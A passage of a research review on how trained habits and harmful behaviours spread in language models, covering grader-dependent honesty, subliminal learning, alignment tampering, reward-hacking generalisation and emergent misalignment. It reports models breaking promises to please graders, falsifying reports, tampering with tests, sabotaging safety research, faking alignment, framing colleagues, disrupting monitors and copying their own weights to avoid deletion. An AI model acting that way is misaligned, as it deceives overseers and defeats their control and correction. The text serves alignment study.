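| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
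|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, made the promise and then used the tool anyway. The researchers chose this transcript as a clear example, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

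The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completing the task did not make an honest model dishonest. The opposite belief had the larger effect, cutting the rate to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because all of them discuss honesty and so make it more salient to the model. Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than one copy with the original model, accounts for this kind of general effect.

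A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report, gave a similar result. The model's beliefs about the grader made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

In this training run, the checkpoint whose coding style followed the grader more closely was also the one whose honesty depended more on the grader. This is encouraging for using harmless choices as a warning sign. However, the honesty comparison covers only two checkpoints of one model, and much else changed between them. The evidence would be more convincing if larger style gaps predicted larger honesty gaps across a range of models. The honesty documents also described situations much like those in the tests, which may have made the beliefs easier to apply than in an unfamiliar situation.

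The belief training can change the tendency it is meant to measure, as a rewarded tracer can. The three models with known loyalties chose the action that favoured their authority in 67% to 72% of conflicts before the training and 37% to 46% afterwards, although that authority remained the favourite. A small gap could therefore mean that the documents had weakened the tendency, or that the model did not recall them. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a gap near zero in a new model would be hard to interpret. More capable models might also recognise the implanted beliefs as false.

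Results from one kind of task may not carry over to others. A model might follow graders when it writes code, because its training rewarded code that passed tests, but follow users in conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task.

The results also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Such training might make a model's behavior depend less on its beliefs about the grader. Or it might teach the model that graders reward honesty. The model would then do better on ordinary honesty tests, but its behavior would depend just as much on its beliefs about the grader. Measuring the grader gap in the same model before and after safety training would help distinguish these outcomes.

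## Habits passed on through training text

A habit can reach a new setting without any reward if one model writes it into text that is then used to train another. This is the main alternative to direct spread through shared parameters, and OpenAI's explanation of the goblins as a feedback loop relies on both. Kou and colleagues found that text can carry a habit, in their case the use of "wait". Most of the experiments below use no reward, so they show how much habits can spread through text alone.

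### Bees, crows and the characters who mention them

*Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, tests which characters in a story influence an assistant trained on it. The researchers generated 8,000 short stories in which one person talks to another, who is helpful in half the stories and dismissive in the other half. In 2,000 stories of each kind, the first person tells the other not to do something, and the other then starts talking about bees if helpful or crows if dismissive. They call these markers tracers.

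They fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on the stories and had another model play a user chatting with it about everyday topics. After two ordinary exchanges, the simulated user told Kimi not to do something. Kimi responded with the helpful characters' marker about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' marker about 10% of the time. It mostly continued to respond as an AI assistant instead of writing a story.

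Bees have nothing to do with being told "don't", so if the assistant brings them up at that moment, the habit almost certainly came from the stories. Having two markers shows which stories. Both have the same trigger and appear equally often, so any general effect of fine-tuning should affect them alike. Bees might still be easier to learn than crows, so the researchers also trained models with the markers swapped. Suppose that uptake is the sum of an effect of the character (*h* for helpful, *d* for dismissive) and an effect of the marker (*b* for bees, *c* for crows). The average gap over the two assignments is then:

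$$\frac{\big[(h+b)-(d+c)\big]+\big[(h+c)-(d+b)\big]}{2} = h-d$$

The marker effects cancel, which leaves the difference between the characters.

The helpful character also had more influence than each of four other rivals. The gap was smallest, about 30% against 20%, when the rival was polite but asked for help instead of giving it. A replication used a rude remark as the trigger, and pirate speech and Shakespearean English as the markers. The assistant again adopted the helpful character's way of speaking more often, whichever rival it had trained with. GPT-4.1 also adopted the helpful character's marker more often, though at lower rates.

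A character seems to influence the model more when it closely resembles the persona the model has adopted. When a system prompt made the trained assistant dismissive, the dismissive characters' marker became the more common of the two. The model had therefore learned both habits, and the persona determined which one appeared. Another rival character was sarcastic, wrote lists and ended every reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt, its marker generally became more common and the helpful character's marker rarer.

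Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which kind of resemblance matters. Another experiment varied only the name of a university, which appeared on things like cups and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 produced the marker of characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters linked to other universities. Nobody had trained the assistant to identify with a university, so developers may find it hard to predict which texts will influence a model most.

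These results make OpenAI's chart of goblin mentions by personality harder to interpret. Mentions increased more in personalities that sounded more like Nerdy, but fine-tuning on playful answers that mention goblins could produce the same pattern without any reward. A habit that weakens as conditions become less similar could therefore have spread through either reward or training text.

Uptake would probably be much lower in ordinary training, where stories make up a small part of the data. When the researchers mixed a base model's training stories with text resembling pretraining data, the markers transferred substantially less. Models did still learn simpler triggered habits when the training examples were mixed with ordinary chat data.

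A trait can also pass through text that never states it. In another set of stories, the narration used body language to suggest that the helper liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, while the helper's words gave no hint of a preference. Two judge models screened out stories that named the preference, so a developer searching the rest for a stated preference would probably have found nothing to remove. Kimi K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time after the "like" stories, 43% after neutral ones, and 16% after the "dislike" stories.

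### Traits hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
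3. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. The student, a copy of the same original model without the cat prompt, learns to imitate the remaining answers.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

The likely explanation is that the cat prompt slightly changes which digits the teacher picks, and that training a copy of the model to pick those digits also shifts the copy's preferences. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found the effect disappears if training skips the tokens on which teacher and student differ.

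This effect could let a marker spread even after it is deleted from the training text, but Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and learns a correction to them. The correction's rank limits its complexity. A student of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, against a baseline of 8.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead.

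The system prompt mattered just as much. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The rate was high only when the test used the same named prompt as the training. Matching the prompts made little difference when they were empty. The trait carried over from numbers to questions about animals, but barely from one system prompt to another. Hidden signals of this kind are therefore a poor explanation for a habit that appears under many prompts.

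But full fine-tuning does not always remove hidden transfer. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model extra training in coding, then asked it to choose between pairs of ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket", in contexts unrelated to code. They used only prompts on which the original model was almost undecided, so that even a slight change could tip the choice. A student trained on 5,664 of these one-word answers solved 51.22% of the problems in a coding test, while a control student trained on the same words paired with the wrong prompts solved 45.88%. This gap of 5.34 points shrank only to 4.67 when the researchers trained all the parameters of both teacher and student.

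The confidence intervals are wide, from about 1 to 9 points, but the student beat its control in all 15 runs of a replication with new teachers. So I think "LoRA artifact" is too strong a description of hidden transfer in general. However, this experiment tested skill rather than a verbal habit, and it used prompts chosen to be unusually revealing.

A student model can also pick up traits of two different models from the same text. A post on the forum LessWrong, *models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, describes students trained on answers that one model wrote while imitating another. The students learned the imitated model's writing style, but their claims about their identity leaned, on average, towards the model that wrote the answers. A shared verbal habit is therefore weak evidence of which model wrote a student's training data.

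### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden trait survives repeated copying. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it continue 30,000 number sequences, and kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those answers, then wrote the numbers for the next copy, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran three of these chains, and only the model that started each one trained on text about owls.

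A program counted how often each model mentioned an owl when asked to choose an animal. The researchers also used a probe to measure how far each model's internal state had moved from the original model's in the direction that owl training moves it. For each chain, they calculated this direction from the teachers of the other two chains.

| Generation | Answers mentioning owls | Probe, as a share of the teacher's value |
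|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0.56 to 0.58 |

The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. The largest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. Over the next nine steps, the rate of mentions fell by an average of about 10% per step, while the probe lost much less.

The two measures diverged most when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. The tenth-generation models never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but the probe was still positive on all 20 test questions, at more than a quarter of its value for the teachers.

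The probe might have detected something else the teachers had in common, so Vo and colleagues also ran a steering experiment. They calculated the average difference between each tenth-generation model's internal state and the original model's, then added it to the original model's state as it wrote. With no system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, compared with none when the difference came from a chain whose teacher had no owl training. This is better evidence than the probe result that the tenth-generation models still carried something specific to owls.

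A tracer can therefore disappear from a model's output while the model still carries the trait. Anyone who counted mentions of owls only without the system prompt would have concluded that the habit had died out, but the same models mentioned owls in a fifth of their answers when the prompt was included. It is an open question whether a model that never mentions owls under any prompt can still pass on the preference.

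The three chains were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because a large share of their answers passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers, so few of its answers passed and the trait did not survive. All the chains used the same base model and low-rank training. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the habit eventually disappears or settles at a low level.

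### Traces that appear and disappear during training

A count made only at the end of training can miss a habit that appeared and then faded. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked how likely student models were to name their teacher's favourite animal throughout training. In some runs, the probability rose sharply and then fell again.

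They also tried a penalty for drifting from the original model, strong at first and then gradually relaxed. For students learning from a biased teacher's solutions to mathematics problems, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. Mathematics accuracy rose almost as much with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0 points). The penalty also worked on a more visible habit, as students trained on French solutions kept answering English questions in English and retained much of the improvement in mathematics. Penalties applied late in training worked less well, probably because the students had already acquired the trait.

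Some of the influence of training data can temporarily lie outside the model's parameters. Many optimisers, the algorithms that update the parameters, keep a running average of recent gradients, the directions in which the data push the parameters. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained a model on numbers from an owl-biased teacher and copied only this average into a matching run that had used neutral numbers. The second model's outputs did not change at first, but further training without the owl-biased numbers produced growing differences in its parameters and internal states.

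In a related experiment, Xu kept the whole training state and continued training in three specially constructed ways. The same earlier exposure lowered the preference for owls in one case, raised it in another and barely affected it in the third, so later training can change the direction of a trait's effect as well as its size. These continuations were short, mostly 8 to 16 updates, and do not show that such traces last through a full training run. Starting the next stage with a fresh optimiser would also erase anything stored only in the optimiser's running average.

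### Whether reuse strengthens a habit

A feedback loop amplifies a habit only if each round of training strengthens it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous model's outputs. In their imitation experiments, each round started again from the original model, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

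The traits mostly held steady or faded. When models trained on documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed a lasting rise in the trait of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In the chat setting, a model trained for superstitious optimism became steadily more extreme in one run, but this didn't happen in any of ten repeats with new random seeds. Models whose traits grew also usually became less coherent, and some ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

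With DPO, by contrast, traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes until they reached an extreme. In each round, Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, then continued training from the latest model. This repeatedly pushes the model away from where it began, whereas imitation gives the student a fixed target. When each round restarted from the original model, growth mostly disappeared, and in the one configuration where it remained, it stopped after the second round.

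A judge model scored these traits, and they were broader than a single word, so the results may not carry over exactly to verbal habits. They still suggest that reusing answers without selection would be more likely to preserve the rate of goblin mentions than to raise it. Selection could raise it. If developers keep only the highest-scoring answers, and those mention goblins more often than the rest, the training text will mention goblins more often than the model normally does.

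### Alignment tampering

Developers often ask raters to compare answers written by the model they are training, so the model's habits determine what the raters can choose between. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) use the title phrase for cases in which a model's outputs influence the preference data so that training reinforces an unwanted behaviour. The model doesn't have to intend this, despite the name. The habit only has to occur more often in the model's better answers.

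Hahm and colleagues built such a model on purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. In 41.21% of pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. In a survey of human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

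The share of answers containing "AI" then rose from 19.4% to 100%, both with DPO and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher in 79.4% of cases. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similar comparisons.

A reward model can make a word more common without being biased towards it. The researchers also tested best-of-*N* sampling, which generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Four independent reward models all gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the answers were otherwise matched. Yet as *N* grew, they selected more answers containing the word, because those answers were better in other ways.

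A simple calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose that each answer contains "AI" with probability *p*, and that every answer with the word scores higher than every answer without it. The selected answer then contains the word with probability:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In one experiment, the researchers removed the dependence on "can you" and used a reward model trained on the resulting preference pairs. The observed rates came close to this limit:

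| Answers generated | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share with "AI" | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Share if "AI" always wins | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

The rise depended on the link between the word and quality. The share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with 16 answers when answers with "AI" were only slightly better, but it did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

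The preference data could also pass the habit to other models. Hahm and colleagues used reward models based on the biased pairs to train two models whose better answers did not tend to contain "AI". The share of answers containing the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. These increases are much smaller than in the engineered model but more relevant to ordinary training, since nobody had built the correlation into these two models. Nobody yet knows how often such correlations arise by themselves.

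In alignment tampering, a habit spreads through both text and reward. If one model's answers contain the habit, they can bias the grader for a later model, and that grader then rewards the habit in conditions where no grader had favoured it before.

### Separating reward from reuse

The most direct way to separate the routes is to apply the same reward with and without reusing the model's outputs. Suppose that experimenters reward a marker only in condition A and count it in condition B. They would need four groups of models, all from the same starting model:

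| | No reuse of outputs | Outputs train a fresh copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward unrelated to the marker | change caused by ordinary training | change caused by reuse in general |
| Same reward plus a bonus for the marker in A | spread within the rewarded model | spread through text |

In the bottom-left group, text cannot carry the marker from A to B. If the marker rises in B by more than it does in the group above, shared parameters are the likely cause, provided that B's grader doesn't favour it and the model isn't acting on beliefs about graders. In the bottom-right group, the fresh copy never receives the reward, so any rise beyond that in the group above must come through the reused outputs. Restarting from the original model matters here, as it did for Roe and colleagues, because continuing from the rewarded model would mix the two routes again.

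"No reuse" has to cover preference pairs as well as SFT examples, since Hahm and colleagues found that a habit can pass through either the pairs or a reward model trained on them. The experimenters should also keep the amount and quality of reused text the same in both right-hand groups, or the copies could differ because one had better training data.

Answers from condition A could be reused as training text with or without A's system prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, "goblin" spread further from generic prompts, so removing A's prompt might turn a habit confined to A into a general one, even if the reward itself had hardly spread. Training one fresh copy of the model with the prompt and another without it would measure this effect.

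Experimenters could train another copy on the same outputs after using a program to remove every answer containing the marker. If the marker still became more common than in a copy trained on similarly filtered outputs from the unrelated reward, the remaining text must have carried a hidden signal. If the marker didn't become more common, its visible use probably caused most of the transfer. They would also have to test with the training prompt, because the owl preference did not appear without it.

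## Whether harmful behaviour spreads the same way

Safety researchers care about the spread of goblin mentions because harmful behaviour might spread the same way. If rewarding playful language in one condition makes a model mention goblins more in others, a reward that accidentally favours cheating in one condition might make it cheat more in others too.

The argument that harmful behaviour spreads the same way is that reinforcement learning uses the same procedure for harmful and harmless outputs. The equation that Li and colleagues derived applies to both. Their experiment also involved a small reward hack, since the habit they tracked was a wrong answer that a faulty grader accepted.

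But the same mechanism can affect a harmless word and a harmful act very differently. Suppose that training in condition A adds 1 to the log-odds of a behaviour in condition B, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. A word that appeared in 1 answer in 1,000 would now appear in about 2.7, a change that can be measured with enough answers. A harmful act that occurred once in 10 million answers would still be extremely rare, while one that occurred in 40% of answers would now occur in 64%. If B's own training also lowers the log-odds of the harmful act by 2, the act becomes rarer than before. A tracer could therefore spread measurably while harmful behaviour did not.

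There are other reasons to doubt that harmful behaviour spreads the way verbal habits do. A word fits into almost any answer, whereas cheating on a test requires a loophole and the skill to find it. Developers train models to avoid harm, but they don't usually train against a harmless word such as "goblin" until somebody complains. Harmful behaviour might also spread through a broad trait such as malice, which can show up in acts that nobody rewarded.

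### Hacks that reach new tasks

Reward hacking is the harmful behaviour most like a verbal habit, because experimenters can reward it on purpose and a program can often detect it. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three smaller models on 1,073 short dialogues. In each, a user explains how they will score the answer, for instance by counting polite phrases, and the assistant writes a poor answer that scores well. A judge model screened out harmful or dishonest content.

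The trained models exploited scoring methods that were not in the training data, preferred graders who knew less, and wrote reward functions that gave the maximum score. In a chess test where the model could tamper with the program, a trained model tried to cheat in 94% of games, although every training dialogue had been a single exchange. The willingness to cheat spread further than the skill. When the prompt told the model to hack, training cut its success rate from 27% to 8%, and training on ordinary answers caused a similar problem.

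Those models learned by imitation, but in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reward to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, on coding problems with loopholes. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. On one set, its rate of hacking rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on a second set, based on software repairs, and on Taylor and colleagues' tasks, where the model already hacked often.

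Their training problems came from a project in which Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to tamper with unit tests. Those models also hacked in environments unlike their training environments, and sometimes found new methods. In one test of parallel computing, a model worked out the answers before the timer started. The hacking spread unevenly, however. In a maze task, the model could have found an exploitable reward function by looking through the files, but it rarely looked. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and only a slight drive to use them.

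So hacking, like the goblins, seems to spread most easily to similar conditions. But we can't compare the two directly, because a model that stops hacking in an unfamiliar task may have lost the inclination or may just not have found the loophole. How often a model uses a word depends much less on its ability.

### Other harms that come along

Training can also bring out harmful behaviour quite unlike what it taught. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is more like the run in which a reward for "Tuesday" also made "iron" more common. This effect is not spread in the sense used so far, because the behaviour in the new condition differs from the trained one.

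Taylor and colleagues found that training on even their harmless hacks could make a model misaligned more broadly. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy its weights. The effect appeared only after training on a wide variety of tasks, and not after training on the coding hacks alone.

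The best-known evidence from reinforcement learning is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models in the company's production coding environments, and the models that learned to hack the reward also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. This setting was more realistic than those of the other experiments described here, but outsiders have no access to the environments or to Claude's weights.

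Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned about the hacks either from the prompt, which asked them not to use the hacks, or from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. These are some of the most misaligned runs, with the share of misaligned answers in each test:

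| Model | Source of hacks | Average of six tests | Highest test | Average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 18% (framing a colleague) | 1.2% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% (framing a colleague) | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 18% (disrupting a monitor) | 1.3% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | documents | 12.8% | 65% (framing a colleague) | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | documents | 10.0% | 39% (framing a colleague) | 4.2% |

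In the framing test, an AI trading assistant learns that its programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. This test accounts for well over half of the average in four of these five runs. Other parts of training also caused some of the misalignment, since Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned even in a control run without hacks. The results were no more consistent when a model learned about the hacks from both sources, as the average rose in three models but fell significantly in GPT-OSS 120B.

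Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the hacks in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Redwood's models are the strongest counterexample. On tests of character and misalignment, both stayed at around 1% or below, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the model during training that hacking was a sign of a broken, misaligned model. It kept hacking, but its misalignment results hardly changed. Both models did become misaligned when they learned insecure code by imitation, so they were not immune to the effect.

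Højmark and colleagues report that these models' coding style also came to follow the grader more closely. Some effect had therefore spread beyond the hacks, and it showed up in a harmless style choice but not in the misalignment tests.

The results may conflict because Redwood never told its models about the hacks. A prompt or document that describes reward hacking may connect it to what the model has read about misaligned AI. Jose and Stastny tested this kind of association by training Llama on about 19,000 documents which said that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it gave significantly more answers based on consequences. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone.

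Existing associations were harder to change. Another 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged, but it became more misaligned after learning to hack. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

If a trained behaviour brings along others associated with it, the spread of "goblin" is weak evidence about whether harm spreads this way, because the word has no obvious link to deceit or sabotage. But training on seemingly harmless content can also lead to misaligned behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated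 questions, which did not happen after training on popular tastes. Researchers who plant an odd habit as a tracer therefore need to check that it is harmless.

### One remedy for both

If harmless and harmful traits spread in the same way, the same intervention should limit both. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction asking for the unwanted trait. They began with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both habits in ordinary conversation. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish in tests without that prompt, but it still often wrote in capitals.

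Tan and colleagues then applied the method to insecure code, to Taylor and colleagues' hacks and to the unpopular tastes. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. They suggest that if the prompt already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

The penalty that Zhao and colleagues used to confine "goblin" to its training prompt also confined reward hacking that a model had learned by imitation. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism but does not prove it. The penalty applies to any change in the model's default behaviour, so it would probably limit most habits, however they spread.

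Inoculation is more informative because its effect depends on what the prompt describes. With insecure code, a similar prompt that did not mention errors failed to prevent misalignment. The prompt about malice prevented it, but the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. So the trait that spread to unrelated questions was probably something like malice rather than a habit of writing bad code. In the Spanish case, by contrast, the model showed the same habit in training and in conversation.

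The evidence on inoculation from reinforcement learning is mixed. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models hacked but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit, and models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment in two of their tests.

Inoculation may also hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models could still misbehave under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, even when those prompts had the opposite meaning. Adding harmless training data can also hide misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the 20% that contained fish were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as one from a user who was bored on a road trip, but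 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The effect was larger with insecure code. When it made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. With a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string, the figure was 22.3%.

Harmless habits can be hidden in the same way, as the owl preference was when Vo and colleagues removed the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that the spread of a habit depends on the model's internal states. Similarly, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more similar a model's internal states were on the training and test prompts before narrow fine-tuning, the more similarly the fine-tuning shifted them. This parallel is some of the better evidence for a shared mechanism, although Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues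 measured shifts in internal states instead of rates of harmful behaviour.

### Training that opposes the harm

Models usually receive some training against harmful behaviour, which can confine the behaviour to one condition. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the share of seriously harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82% on new requests in mathematical form, but had barely risen on plain requests.

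The penalty explains the result for plain requests. But the rate also barely rose for requests written as a story or introduced by "Hypothetically", which were not part of the training. It rose somewhat for requests written as code, which look more like mathematics. The model may have treated stories as a kind of plain request, in which case the penalty's effect also spread. This experiment doesn't show how far harmful answers would spread without a penalty, which is the closer comparison with goblins.

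Opposing training was less effective when it came earlier. Khursheed and colleagues first taught some copies of the model a constitution with five rules, including one against harm. After 60 steps of the later training, these copies gave harmful answers to 60% of the mathematical requests, and after 120 steps they had roughly caught up with the original model. Copies that learned a constitution without the rule against harm were delayed about as much, so that rule was not responsible for the delay.

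The constitution did change how the models reasoned. The copies argued that their rules did not apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". Verbal habits rarely have to overcome a rule like this, which is another reason to expect them to spread at a different rate from harmful behaviour.

### Markers that part from the behaviour

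Two of the five rules in the constitution were harmless preferences, one for certain cheeses and the other for America. Khursheed and colleagues included them as easily measured signs of whether a model still followed its constitution. The preference for cheeses mostly survived the later training, even in models that had learned to give harmful answers. The preference for America often faded, but it also faded when the later training rewarded nothing harmful. A developer who relied on either preference would have misjudged whether a model still followed the rule against harm.

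In o3, by contrast, coding style and honesty both came to depend more on the grader, perhaps because both followed the model's beliefs about what the grader would reward. A taste in cheese and a refusal to help with weapons were connected only by appearing in the same constitution. A harmless habit is probably a useful warning sign only when it shares a cause with the harmful behaviour.

A marker can even spread completely while the rewarded behaviour disappears. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, using Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They gave it the same multiple-choice questions in two conditions that differed only in their label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Fine-tuning taught the model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers correctly in A and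 refuses in B, while Bob does the reverse. Every answer begins with the character's name.

If the model answers as Alice with probability *w*, and each character is right with probability *a* when it tries, then:

$$\text{accuracy in A} = w\,a, \qquad \text{accuracy in B} = (1-w)\,a$$

The researchers then rewarded correct answers in A only. Alice earns more reward there than Bob, so *w* rose from about 0.5 to almost 1. Accuracy in A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy in B fell from 40% to zero. The formula predicts that accuracy in A will double. It rose by less because the researchers measured it with random sampling switched off. In preliminary runs with sampling, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%.

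The reward did not depend on the name "Alice", but the name became dominant in both conditions. Its spread shows that training in A changed the model's behaviour in B, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model also learned to answer correctly in B. Similarly, a policy could cheat in one condition and behave well in another, even if the same verbal habit appears in both.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately created this link between the name and the behaviour, so their result shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common. The pattern also appeared in versions of Qwen and Llama and in a much larger Gemma, so it is not specific to one model.

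### What a search for one word misses

The goblins have also prompted the argument that people notice only a small part of reward's side effects. OpenAI could find the goblins by searching for a noun, but a search like that would not reveal that a model had become overconfident, had started to use a tool more often, or now framed ambiguous questions differently.

Some evidence suggests that less conspicuous habits are common. *Chunky Post-Training* describes an automated search for ordinary behaviours that appear in the wrong context. The search starts from a written description of a failure and repeatedly adjusts its prompts to produce that failure. Two of the paper's examples could not have been detected from any single word. When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 responded with computer code to a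 message that merely contained several sentences beginning with "if".

The search produced 75 prompts for each model and type of failure. Of the prompts meant to provoke needless contradiction, 52% succeeded with Haiku 4.5 and 9% with Opus 4.5. These figures don't show how often users meet the problem, because the search looked for prompts that cause it. The failures often recurred when the researchers reworded the prompts. For the open model Tülu 3, the researchers traced several failures to patterns in the SFT data, so such habits do not always come from reward.

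People sometimes notice changes in tool use too. Xiaomi found its model's repeated tool calls and counted them using a simple definition. Noticing a change depends on having thought of something to count, and nouns are just the easiest thing to count.

The argument is right that known cases are a biased sample, but it doesn't follow that hidden cases are numerous. Suppose that developers apply *n* rewards, that a share *s* of them change behaviour in other conditions, and that people notice a share *v* of those changes. Then:

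$$\text{noticed cases} = n \times s \times v$$

If developers have applied 1,000 rewards and people have noticed one case of spread, perhaps only one reward in 1,000 spreads and people always notice, or perhaps half spread and people notice one case in 500. The goblin case fits both explanations equally well. From known cases we can tell that spread happens, but not how often. To estimate that rate, *s*, someone would have to choose a set of rewards before knowing their effects and check each one for spread.

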